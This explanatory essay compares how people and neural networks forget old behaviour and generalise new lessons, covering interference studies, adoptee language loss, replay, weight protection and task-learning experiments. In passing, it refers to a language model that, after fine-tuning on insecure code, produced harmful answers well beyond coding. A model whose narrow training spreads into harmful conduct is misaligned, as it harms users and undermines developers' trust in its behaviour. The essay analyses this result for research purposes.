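People are much worse at keeping things they have memorised. When learning something new damages an older memory, psychologists call it retroactive interference. In the standard experiment, a participant learns a list of paired words or syllables, answering each cue (A) with a response (B), and then learns a second list that pairs the same cues with different responses (C). The experimenter then tests how much of the first list the participant remembers.

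In *"Fate" of First-List Associations in Transfer Theory*, Barnes and Underwood (1959) taught participants two lists that paired the same cues with different responses, and varied how long participants practised the second list. They then showed each cue and asked for both responses, without time pressure, so participants didn't have to choose between the old response and the new one. After one round on the second list, participants still remembered most of the first. After 20 rounds, they remembered only about half. The loss was gradual, but large for a few minutes of new learning.

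When the new response was close in meaning to the old one, participants forgot very little, perhaps because they used the old response to get to the new one. Interference was therefore strongest when the same cue called for an unrelated response. This suggests that a month of sabotage might damage the programmer's habit of writing secure code, because a customer's request is the cue for both the sabotage and the secure code. It gives no reason to think that she would forget how to give a friend marriage advice.

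People in these experiments learned the pairs in one sitting and had no reason to care about them. People practise a disposition such as honesty for years, in many situations, so it ought to be harder to dislodge. First languages are a better test in this respect, since even a young child has practised one for thousands of hours.

### Losing a first language

Children adopted into a family abroad often suddenly stop hearing their first language. The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language* reports that they usually forget it within months, sometimes even when their new parents try to help them keep it. This happens to infants and to children as old as nine.

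Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*, tested how much Korean remained in eight adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better than French people at telling Korean sentences from sentences in other foreign languages, or at recognising Korean words. Their brain scans showed no special response to Korean either. The researchers suggested that French might have completely replaced Korean. If so, humans, like neural networks, can lose a well-practised ability almost entirely when they learn a new one.

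Later studies found traces of the lost languages with more sensitive tests. *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (Pierce, Klein and colleagues, 2014) studied girls who had moved from China at an average age of about 13 months and had heard only French since. According to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*, the team scanned 48 girls aged 9 to 17, including comparison groups. When the adoptees heard the tones that distinguish Chinese words, their brain activity resembled that of girls who still spoke Chinese and differed from that of girls who had only ever known French. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that early Chinese also affected how adoptees processed French. They did a French memory task as well as other children, but also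 used brain regions involved in cognitive control.

In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) measured the brain's electrical responses to syllables in 19 young adults who had moved from China to Sweden as small children. The syllables were played while the participants watched a silent comedy. Their brains responded more strongly to a change of Chinese tone than to a change of Swedish vowel, as the brains of native Chinese speakers did, even though none of them could speak Chinese. In Swedish speakers without this background, the two responses were about equal. People with stronger responses to the tones did not have weaker responses to the vowels, so keeping the old sensitivity apparently didn't interfere with learning Swedish.

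A trace can also make relearning easier. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) compared 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea with 29 matched Dutch adults. The adoptees recognised no more Korean childhood words than the others. Everyone then practised telling apart three Korean consonants that sound much like a Dutch "t", in 13 sessions over less than two weeks. The adoptees learned faster, and their pronunciation also improved more, although the training covered only listening. Those who had left Korea before six months old had the same advantage as those who had left as toddlers or later.

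These people could no longer speak or understand their first language, but some of what they had learned survived and showed up in brain measurements or when they started learning it again. The retention premise is about behaviour, so the loss counts against it, at least for children whose old environment disappears. Adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language so thoroughly. A network that no longer shows an old behaviour may likewise not have lost everything that produced it.

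### Do narrow lessons spread in people?

People might keep their old habits and still apply a new one too widely. The best-known dispute about this concerns economics students, who spend years studying models in which everyone pursues their own interests.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Economics students betrayed their partners about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%. Students in other subjects became more cooperative as they approached graduation, but economics students showed much less of this trend, which suggests that the gap is not only due to selfish people choosing economics. Jackson's soldiers similarly matured more slowly without getting worse.

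The researchers also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money. More students moved towards dishonest answers in a class taught by a game theory specialist than in an astronomy class. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence about conduct. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen left real envelopes containing $10 in classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, and students in other classes returned 31%. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examined real donations to two student funds at the University of Zurich, and attributed the difference between economists and others to who chose to study economics, not to what they learned.

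The evidence leans towards selection, and any effect of the teaching itself looks small. Economics is also a milder lesson than the insecure code, because its teachers mostly describe and explain selfish behaviour, whereas the model produced the harmful answers itself, thousands of times.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, asked 80 volunteers to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, the volunteers earned more if they misled the partner. Their lies started small and grew over the session, but only when lying benefited the volunteers themselves. In those whose brains were scanned, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as the lies continued, and a sharper drop predicted a bigger lie next time.

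This experiment shows a habit becoming stronger in one task over about an hour. It doesn't show that the habit spread, because nobody tested whether the same people also lied to their families. To match the insecure-code experiment, which asked a model trained on code about marriage, the researchers would have had to ask participants about something equally remote from pennies.

During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert American prisoners to communism. Edgar Schein, a psychologist working for the US Army, interviewed returning prisoners and described the programme in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors removed leaders, planted informers to break up friendships and held back encouraging letters. They made prisoners attend lectures and discussions, and treated those who cooperated better. Many cooperated to some degree, for example by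 signing peace petitions, but Schein found few real conversions. Only 21 of the several thousand American survivors refused to go home.

The prisoners' conduct changed a lot, but their convictions changed much less. They knew that their captors were trying to manipulate them, and they could sign a petition without believing it. Their case shows that producing the wanted behaviour under pressure is poor evidence of a new disposition. It doesn't show whether a model can also comply with fine-tuning without changing its disposition.

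### The problem of dose

Most of this evidence comes from people who had brief lessons, chose what they learned, or carried on with the rest of their lives while learning. These conditions may therefore explain people's stability as much as human nature does. The clearest evidence that these conditions matter comes from the language studies, in which children who stopped hearing their first language altogether lost the ability to use it, though their youth must also have played a part. The prisoners of war are evidence against this explanation, since they kept most of their convictions through months or years of pressure in an environment their captors controlled. However, they were adults and had fellow prisoners who remembered the same home.

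It isn't clear how to compare the size of a lesson for a person with its size for a network. One way is to count examples. The insecure-code model trained on 6,000 of them, so a programmer working 22 days in a month would have to write about 270 insecure programs a day to match it. Another way is to measure how much of the learner's current experience the lesson takes up. If the programmer works eight hours a day and is awake for sixteen, her job fills a little over a third of her waking hours that month, and she spends the rest on friends, meals and other activities that exercise her usual character. The insecure code was all of the model's new training. By either measure, the model's lesson was much larger than hers, so its greater change is less surprising.

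The comparison reverses if dose means a share of everything the learner has ever learned. A month is about 0.3% of the life of a 30-year-old. Pretraining uses at least billions of examples, so 6,000 more are less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. By this measure, the model received a far smaller lesson than the programmer but changed far more. Dilution can therefore explain why people look stable only if a lesson's share of the current month matters more than its share of a lifetime. It may matter more, because gradient descent responds only to the current examples, while a person keeps learning from her old surroundings. But then a fair comparison would mainly need to match the mix of current experience, which no study of soldiers or students has done. Researchers can match it only in small laboratory tasks, where people and networks get the same examples in the same order.

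## Why does a network lose old behaviour when it is trained on new data?

A network forgets because new training changes the same weights that produce its old behaviour. How much it forgets depends on how much the new and old behaviour rely on the same weights. A reader can work this out by hand for a very small network.

### What one training step does to another task

Suppose a network has learned task A, and a developer now trains it on task B. The error on each task has a slope for every weight, and the list of these slopes is the task's gradient. A step of gradient descent on B changes each weight by −η times its slope in B's gradient. Multiplying each of these changes by the matching slope for A, and adding up the results, gives the effect on A:

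change in error on A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the two gradients, and the dot product g_A · g_B is the sum of the products of their matching slopes. The formula is approximate because the slopes change as the weights move. The part it omits is of order η², which is tiny when the steps are small (*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, 2026).

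If the dot product is positive, a step on B also reduces the error on A. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls this transfer. If the dot product is negative, the step increases the error on A, which the paper calls interference. The sign is the same whichever task came first, because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A.

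### An example with two weights

A simple example is a network with two inputs and two weights, whose output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1, and training from weights of zero gives the weights (1, 0). In task B, the correct output for the input (0.8, 0.6) is 0. After training on task A, the network outputs 0.8 for this input, so training on task B will change its weights.

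The error on A is zero at this point, so its slopes are zero too, and the formula gives no change for the very first step. But the network's *answer* on A does change. If the error is half the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one, each step on B changes the answer on A by:

−η × (answer on B − right answer on B) × (x_A · x_B)

The last factor is the overlap between the two inputs, which is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step therefore lowers the answer on A by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Further steps continue in the same direction:

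| Steps on B | Weights | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.68, −0.24) | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.52, −0.36) | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.44, −0.42) | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Many | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |

The network has learned B perfectly and lost most of A. If the overlap were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the answer on A would fall only to 0.99.

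The network loses the old behaviour even though it has the capacity to do both tasks. Interleaving the two tasks leads to the weights (1, −1.33), which give the right answer on both. Training on B alone never reaches those weights, because it stops as soon as B is right. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, which can forget one task while learning another but can learn both if the examples are mixed.

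Returning to A also helps. If the developer repeatedly trains the network fully on A and then fully on B, the answer on A after each round of B is 0.36, then 0.59, 0.74 and 0.83. The order of training matters in larger linear models too. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) shows that forgetting can range from zero to arbitrarily high, depending on the tasks and their order, and that the angles between tasks affect it.

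### Why overlap also makes new behaviour spread

Overlap can also help. Suppose the network starts with both weights at zero and learns that the right answer to (0.8, 0.6) is 1. Its weights become (0.8, 0.6), so it answers 0.8 to the input (1, 0), which it has never seen. If the right answer there is also 1, the network has learned most of task A without training on it. With an overlap of 0.1, it would have answered only 0.1. Removing all overlap would prevent forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing about one situation from another.

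A network tends to lose old behaviour when the new data requires different answers to inputs like the old ones. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* found in a simple mathematical model that this combination is catastrophic for both retention and transfer, while different inputs with similar answers are relatively harmless. People who learn lists of word pairs also forget most when an old cue is paired with a new, unrelated response.

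In the example, forgetting A means that what the network learned from B has spread to A's input. Protecting A doesn't stop it from spreading to other inputs. Before training on B, the network's answer to a third input, (0.6, 0.8), which neither task covers, is 0.6. Training on B alone moves this answer to −0.17. Interleaving A and B keeps the answer on A exactly right but moves the third answer further, to −0.47. A developer who checked only A would not see this change.

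In a language model, overlap depends on how the weights affect each answer, which nobody can tell from the text of the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. One factor measures how far changes to the same weights move both answers. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that this kind of influence is symmetric, and cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If it does stay stable, a developer could measure some overlaps beforehand and estimate which answers fine-tuning will affect. Someone reasoning from human behaviour would have to guess the overlaps from what the prompts mean, but subjects that people see as unrelated, such as code and marriage, may overlap in the weights.

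### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew early on that new training would damage old learning, but they expected the damage to be mild. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors suggested in 1986 that when a network learns a new task, the effects of the many small weight changes on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes how they taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, and then trained it on the corresponding sums with two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

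McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network the kind of word-pair lists that psychologists give people. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compare the results with Barnes and Underwood's finding that people lose the first list only gradually. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right.

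This comparison put the network at a disadvantage, because the people had known their language for decades while the network started from random weights. When McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from a domain with a lot of regular structure, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. New items resembled what the networks had already learned, so learning them required little change. Some of the forgetting was also shallow. A network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, much as the Korean adoptees relearned consonants faster than other Dutch adults learned them. Later work found that not all forgetting in networks is shallow.

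### How the brain may avoid the problem

In their complementary learning systems theory, McClelland and colleagues proposed that people forget gradually because the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, quickly stores each new episode. It then replays the episode to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, between other experiences. The neocortex changes its connections only slightly each time, so it can add new knowledge without overwriting the old.

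Part of the evidence came from HM, a patient who had large parts of his hippocampal system surgically removed. He could barely form new memories of events, and he lost memories from the weeks or months before the operation, but much older memories seemed intact. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience erased the memory, while the same damage done later affected it much less. Both findings suggest that memories gradually stop depending on the hippocampus.

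McClelland and colleagues also simulated what would happen to a neocortex without this protection. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, and taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly, but came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish also swim and can't fly, but its answers about other birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old material, the network learned more slowly and showed hardly any interference. Here, interleaving limited both forgetting and the spread of the penguin facts to other animals, because the old material covered those animals.

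Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland describe later evidence for replay in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* When rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus repeat the firing patterns of recent experience at about 20 times the original speed. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry this replay impairs the formation of lasting memories. The hippocampus also seems to store similar events in very different patterns. In one of its regions, only about 0.5–1% of cells are active at a time, so two memories share few cells. Patterns in the neocortex overlap more, which helps it to generalise. The brain seems to get the benefits of both low and high overlap by keeping the two kinds of pattern in separate places.

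Animals can also seem to lose old learning completely when they learn things one after another. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. French takes this as possible evidence of catastrophic forgetting in the first group, though rats that just follow the current schedule might behave the same way.

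Most of this research concerns facts, events and simple skills. Patients like HM can still acquire some skills through practice, so not all learning depends on the hippocampus. None of these studies shows that replay protects a disposition such as honesty.

### Replay in artificial networks

Developers can imitate replay by storing old examples and mixing them with the new ones. The network then reduces a combined error:

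L = L_new + λ · L_replay

The number λ sets how much the old examples count. If the old data are gone, the network can help generate substitutes. In 1995 Anthony Robins fed random inputs into a trained network and recorded its outputs. Mixing these input-output pairs into the new training data greatly reduced forgetting, though real old examples worked better.

Language models are well suited to this because they can write text like the text they learned from. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time. In another run, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one. Training on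 these examples as well as the new task eliminated the forgetting.

Mixing a little old data into the new training can be enough to prevent forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on material such as emails, mathematics and legal texts. Making 1% of the training mixture pretraining data prevented the models from forgetting that data, and they learned the new material almost as well. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a little may be enough because keeping something is usually easier than learning it in the first place.

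Replay can't help if no setting of the weights fits both the old and the new data. In the two-weight example, suppose the network must also answer 0 to the input (0, 1). This requires w2 to be 0, and task A requires w1 to be 1, so the network must answer 0.8 on B, which is wrong. No mix of examples can fix this. Marek and colleagues found the same limit in a model with 6 million weights that they had pretrained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even with replay, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Models of that size with less pretraining forgot less.

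### Protecting the important weights

Another method protects old learning without using old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, based it on findings in mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its brain cells grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. If researchers erase only the enlarged parts, the mouse loses the skill.

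Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (w_i − a_i)²

Here a_i is the value of weight i after task A, and F_i estimates how sharply the error on A rises when that weight changes. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to A. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

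The two-weight example shows why the stiffness should vary between weights. The answer on A depends only on w1, so F is 1 for w1 and 0 for w2. The spring therefore holds w1 at 1 and leaves w2 free. Training on B alone then ends at (1, −1.33), the same solution as interleaving. If both weights had equally stiff springs, with λ and both values of F set to 1, training would stop at (0.68, −0.24), and the network would have lost part of A and learned only half of B.

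Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the images' pixels differently. Ordinary training destroyed performance on the first task, and penalising changes to every weight equally kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it did well on both. The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. Without the method, an agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, but with it, agents learned several. These agents also replayed recent experience within each game, so the method wasn't their only protection against forgetting. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on image tasks but slightly impairs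 new learning.

The method works less well when old and new tasks need the same weights. If the network in the example learns (0.8, 0.6) first, both weights matter to the old task, so the penalty resists changes to both. The network then has to lose some performance on the old task or learn the new one imperfectly, although weights that satisfy both still exist. This happens because the penalty applies to each weight separately, even when a change in one would make up for a change in another. *Affect and Effect* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks trained to recognise emotions from brain signals, one person at a time. The gradients for different people continued to conflict despite the penalty, and protecting the shared weights made the networks worse at learning the next person's signals.

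### Is this a lasting difference between people and networks?

Replay and weight protection both work with ordinary networks and gradient descent, and developers can choose whether to use them. A network that forgets everything under one training regime may therefore forget almost nothing under another, so the sensitivity premise is partly a claim about how developers train networks.

People get mixed experience from daily life, and probably from replay in the brain as well. The adopted children who lost their first languages presumably had a working hippocampus, so replay was evidently not enough once they stopped hearing those languages.

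An ordinary adult is therefore a poor analogy for a network that trains only on one narrow set of examples. The analogy may be better, at least for retention, when the network keeps training on the old data alongside the new.

Even then, the developer has to mix in the right material. The experiments with replay and penalties measured performance on sums, digits, games and text prediction, not dispositions such as honesty. Mixing in a little pretraining text can keep a model good at predicting such text, but that doesn't guarantee that an assistant will stay honest under pressure, because it may have learned to do so only in post-training. To protect that honesty, the developer would probably have to include examples of it, so they would need to know beforehand that the new training might damage it.

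## What happens when people and networks learn the same tasks in the same order?

Most of the evidence so far compares people who learned one thing with networks that learned another, but a few experiments have given both the same small tasks in the same order. Two of the most detailed come from Christopher Summerfield's group at the University of Oxford. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that people learn well from the kind of training that makes networks forget. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people and networks forget under the same conditions. The two results are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because the experiments varied different things.

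### Practising one rule at a time

In the 2018 experiment, about 200 adults chose which trees to plant in two imaginary gardens. On each trial they saw a picture of one garden, then a tree, and decided whether to plant it. The trees differed in how leafy and how branchy they were. In one garden only leafiness determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only branchiness did. Participants weren't told this and had to work it out from the points they won and lost.

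Each participant had 200 training trials in each garden. One group had blocked training, finishing all 200 trials in one garden before starting on the other. The other groups switched gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. Everyone then took the same test on new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group that had switched only once did best, beating the random-order group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that switched every two trials by 0.80. It was ahead even on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had practised only one such change. Its members tended to learn a separate rule for each garden, while people who trained in random order were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both, such as planting any tree with plenty of leaves and branches.

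The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on the same task, with 10,000 trials per garden. Networks trained on the gardens in random order soon performed almost perfectly in both. Networks trained on one garden after the other mastered the second but fell to chance accuracy in the first.

As in the word-pair comparison, people had a head start, because they had seen trees all their lives. In a further test, Flesch and colleagues first trained part of a network to compress and redraw pictures of trees, which taught it to represent leafiness and branchiness. This reduced how much the network forgot about the first garden but didn't stop the forgetting. Before another experiment, human participants arranged the trees by similarity, and those who already sorted them by leaves and branches gained more from blocked training. Some of the human advantage therefore probably comes from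 what people know beforehand.

People don't always learn best in blocks, either. When each garden's rule combined leaves and branches in a way that is hard to put into words, all four groups did about equally well. In *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025) taught 89 people three ways of classifying insects. Blocked training gave higher accuracy than interleaved training during the lessons (80% against 67%), but the groups were almost level at the test (75% and 73%). In a second experiment, 103 people saw the insect before the cue and used meaningful labels such as "cold" and "warm", and the blocked group stayed ahead. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a single task in which the answer depended on a combination of colour and movement.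 Both people and networks did worse when they started with some combinations and the others were introduced gradually.

The retention premise requires only that people keep the first rule while they practise the second, not that blocked training helps them. In the garden and insect experiments, people did no worse at the test after blocked training than after mixed training, whereas the networks performed at chance in the first garden after blocked training.

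### Networks that copy the human pattern

A standard network could avoid this forgetting by using the picture of the garden to select which rule to apply. But the picture never changes while the network trains on one garden, so the network can get every answer right while ignoring it. Training on the second garden then overwrites the only rule the network has learned. Something like this may happen in fine-tuning on insecure code. Every example is a request for code, so the model can fit the examples without learning to limit the new behaviour to such requests.

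*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes two additions to gradient descent that together produce the human pattern. The network received simple images of blurred spots instead of trees, along with two extra inputs that signalled the current task.

One addition makes mixed training harder. The task signal is "sluggish", meaning that it carries over part of the signal from earlier trials:

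signal = (1 − α) · current cue + α · previous signal

If α is 0, nothing carries over. If α is 0.5, the input for the current task soon gets close to 1 during a long block, and the input for the other task gets close to 0. When the tasks alternate instead, the inputs settle at about 0.67 and 0.33, so the signal never clearly identifies the task. The network then drifts towards one compromise rule for both tasks, as people did.

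The other addition helps the network retain the first task. After each step of gradient descent, the network strengthens the connections between the inputs that cue the task and whichever hidden units (the units between input and output) are active at the same time. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. Each task's cue gradually comes to switch on the hidden units that are useful for that task and switch off many of the others, which is called gating. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights of a unit that is off, so much of what the network learned for the first task survives training on the second.

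Given only 200 trials per task, as people were, these networks did better after blocked training than after mixed training and made the same kinds of errors as people. But the researchers built the networks to match human data, and the match depended on carefully balancing the learning rates of the two kinds of step. The networks also forgot more as the blocks got longer, and the method relies on a clear cue for each task.

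Blocked training can also help people learn the patterns that stories follow. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly guessed what would happen next. A story's starting place, such as the Jungle Brew House or the Deep Ocean Cafe, showed which of two patterns it would follow, but participants had to discover this themselves. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* models a similar task, in which people learned quickly when one pattern continued for many stories and struggled when the patterns alternated. A standard network failed in the blocked condition, while a network that keeps track of its current context matched people in both conditions.

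In-context learning in language models may already benefit from blocks. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compared in-context learning with learning through changes to the weights. After training on many simple sorting tasks, a small network could learn a new rule from 32 examples in its input, and it learned better when the examples came in blocks. When a rule was too complicated to learn this way, the network had to learn it by changing its weights, and blocked training made it forget. The small network benefited from blocks because its earlier training had used them, but existing large language models benefited from them too. People's success with blocked lessons may therefore be a better guide to what a model learns from its prompt than to what fine-tuning does to it.

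### Plants on a ring

Holton and colleagues gave everyone blocked training and varied how similar the two rules were. Participants learned where imaginary plants grow on a planet, shown on screen as a ring. Each plant had a summer position and a winter position, and within a task the winter position was always the same angle away from the summer one. If the rule was 120° clockwise, for example, a plant at 10° in summer was at 130° in winter. Participants had to memorise the summer positions, but they could work out the winter ones once they noticed the rule.

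Participants learned six plants under rule A, then six new plants under rule B, and then returned to the first six without feedback on the winter positions. Rule B was identical to rule A for one group, 30° different for another and 180° different for a third. The new plants were the only sign that a new task had begun. Each of the 305 participants was matched with a network that received the same plants in the same order, but with 100 repetitions of the training because networks learn more slowly.

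The researchers measured transfer as the change in accuracy on winter positions when the new plants first appeared. Accuracy was 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one on the opposite side of the ring. They measured interference as the probability that a learner used rule B on the old plants at the end.

People and networks both did better at the start of the new task when its rule was identical or similar to the old one than when it was opposite. Both also used rule B on the old plants more often when the rules were similar than when they were opposite. The researchers give the example of language learners, who find Italian easier after French than after Korean, but may then start using Italian words in French.

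The effects were much larger in networks than in people. Among people, the 30° group began the new task about 0.18 more accurate than the 180° group. Among networks, the gap was 0.80. The networks seem to have applied the old rule unchanged. An error of 30° lowers accuracy by 0.17 on this scale, which is the average drop for the 30° networks. In the 180° group, applying the old rule put the networks' answers almost exactly opposite the correct ones on the ring, whereas people's answers were widely scattered. At the end, the 30° networks used rule B on the old plants almost every time and the 180° networks never did, while people were less extreme. People were therefore a good guide to when these networks would forget, but a poor guide to how much they would forget.

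### Shared and orthogonal subspaces

These networks were simple enough for the researchers to see why similar rules interfered. Each had 50 hidden units, so its response to a plant was a list of 50 numbers, or a point in a 50-dimensional space. The points for one task's plants lay close to a plane. When the rules were identical or 30° apart, both tasks used the same plane. When the rules were opposite, the network formed a new plane for task B at right angles to task A's.

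The same output weights turn the points in both planes into answers. If the tasks share a plane, adjusting these weights to correct the answers for B also changes the answers for A. If the planes are orthogonal, the adjustment doesn't affect the answers for A, just as two inputs with zero overlap don't interfere in the two-weight network.

The overlap between the correct answers under two rules helps to explain why opposite rules got separate planes. The network gives each position as a pair of coordinates, so its full answer for a plant, summer and winter together, is four numbers. For two plants with the same summer position, one under each rule, the dot product of the correct answers is 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the rules. This is 2 for identical rules, 1.87 for rules 30° apart and 0 for opposite rules. By this measure, the 30° rule is almost the same task as the old one,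 and the network can learn it by adjusting what it already has. The opposite rule has no overlap with the old one, so the network has to build something new, and its error hardly fell at first. Only a difference of exactly 180° brings the overlap to zero, so the least similar rule in this experiment was also a special case.

An identical rule can't cause errors on the old plants either, so interference was worst when the two rules were moderately similar. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier studies that also found most forgetting at intermediate similarity. But *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), which measured similarity by how many categories two tasks shared, found that networks forgot more as tasks became less similar. People in the older word-pair experiments also forgot most when the new response was unrelated to the old one, but the cue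 in those experiments stayed the same, whereas Holton's second task had new plants. To predict forgetting from similarity, one has to specify whether the situations, the right answers or the rule connecting them are similar.

Holton and colleagues did not scan anyone's brain, so they could not tell whether people separate tasks in this way. The garden task provides some evidence that they do. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes scans of people who had learned that task in blocks. Activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex fitted a pattern in which the two gardens occupied orthogonal planes.

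### Lumpers and splitters

People in the 30° group fell into two distinct clusters. Of the 80 who had learned rule B, 38 (47.5%) then used it on the old plants, while the other 42 went back to rule A. The researchers call the former lumpers and the latter splitters, Darwin's terms for naturalists who preferred to merge species and those who preferred to divide them.

Lumpers did better than splitters on some measures and worse on others. For one plant in task A, participants never got feedback on the winter position, so they could only work it out from the rule. Lumpers averaged 0.81 on this plant and splitters 0.69. Lumpers also coped better with the switch to task B. But they were worse at remembering summer positions and at recalling whether they had first seen a plant in task A or task B.

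To reproduce the two groups, the researchers varied the size of the networks' random starting weights. Small starting weights produce the rich regime, which the main experiment used. The hidden units respond only faintly at first, so training has to build up their responses, which come to reflect the structure of the task. With large starting weights, the network is in the lazy regime, where each plant produces its own strong, random pattern in the hidden units even before training. Training then mostly changes the output weights and leaves these patterns much the same. The network can easily tell plants apart, but little of what it learns about one carries over to another.

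| | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of rule B on old plants | Low | High | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Change in accuracy at start of task B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on summer positions | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

In every row of the table, rich networks differ from lazy ones in the same direction as lumpers differ from splitters. The two tasks' planes were less than 1° apart in rich networks and about 75° apart in lazy ones. None of the networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules matched the splitters, who kept the old rule and generalised poorly.

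The people who extended a rule furthest to an untrained plant were also the ones who lost the old rule. If this holds more widely, a network that generalises broadly from new training should be at greater risk of losing related old behaviour. The risk can depend on how the network is built. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) ran the ring task on networks with a separate module for each task. In the rich regime, the modules kept dissimilar tasks further apart than similar ones, which a single network did not do. In the lazy regime, modules made little difference.

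### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Flesch and colleagues compared different orders of training and measured accuracy on a later mixed test. Holton and colleagues trained everyone in blocks and measured which rule people used when they returned to the old task. They had no group that trained on the tasks mixed together, so their results can't show whether blocks helped or harmed people. It is possible that blocks help people keep two very different rules apart, while about half of people still confuse two similar ones.

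The cues also differed. In the garden task, a picture showed participants which rule applied on every trial, even during the test. In the ring task, they had only the plants to go by. Some lumpers may have remembered rule A but concluded that the seasons had changed for the whole planet. They got no feedback on winter positions, so they could not find out that they were wrong. For them, using rule B would be a mistaken inference rather than a loss of memory. But lumpers also had a poorer memory of when they had first met each plant, which suggests that many had merged the two tasks.

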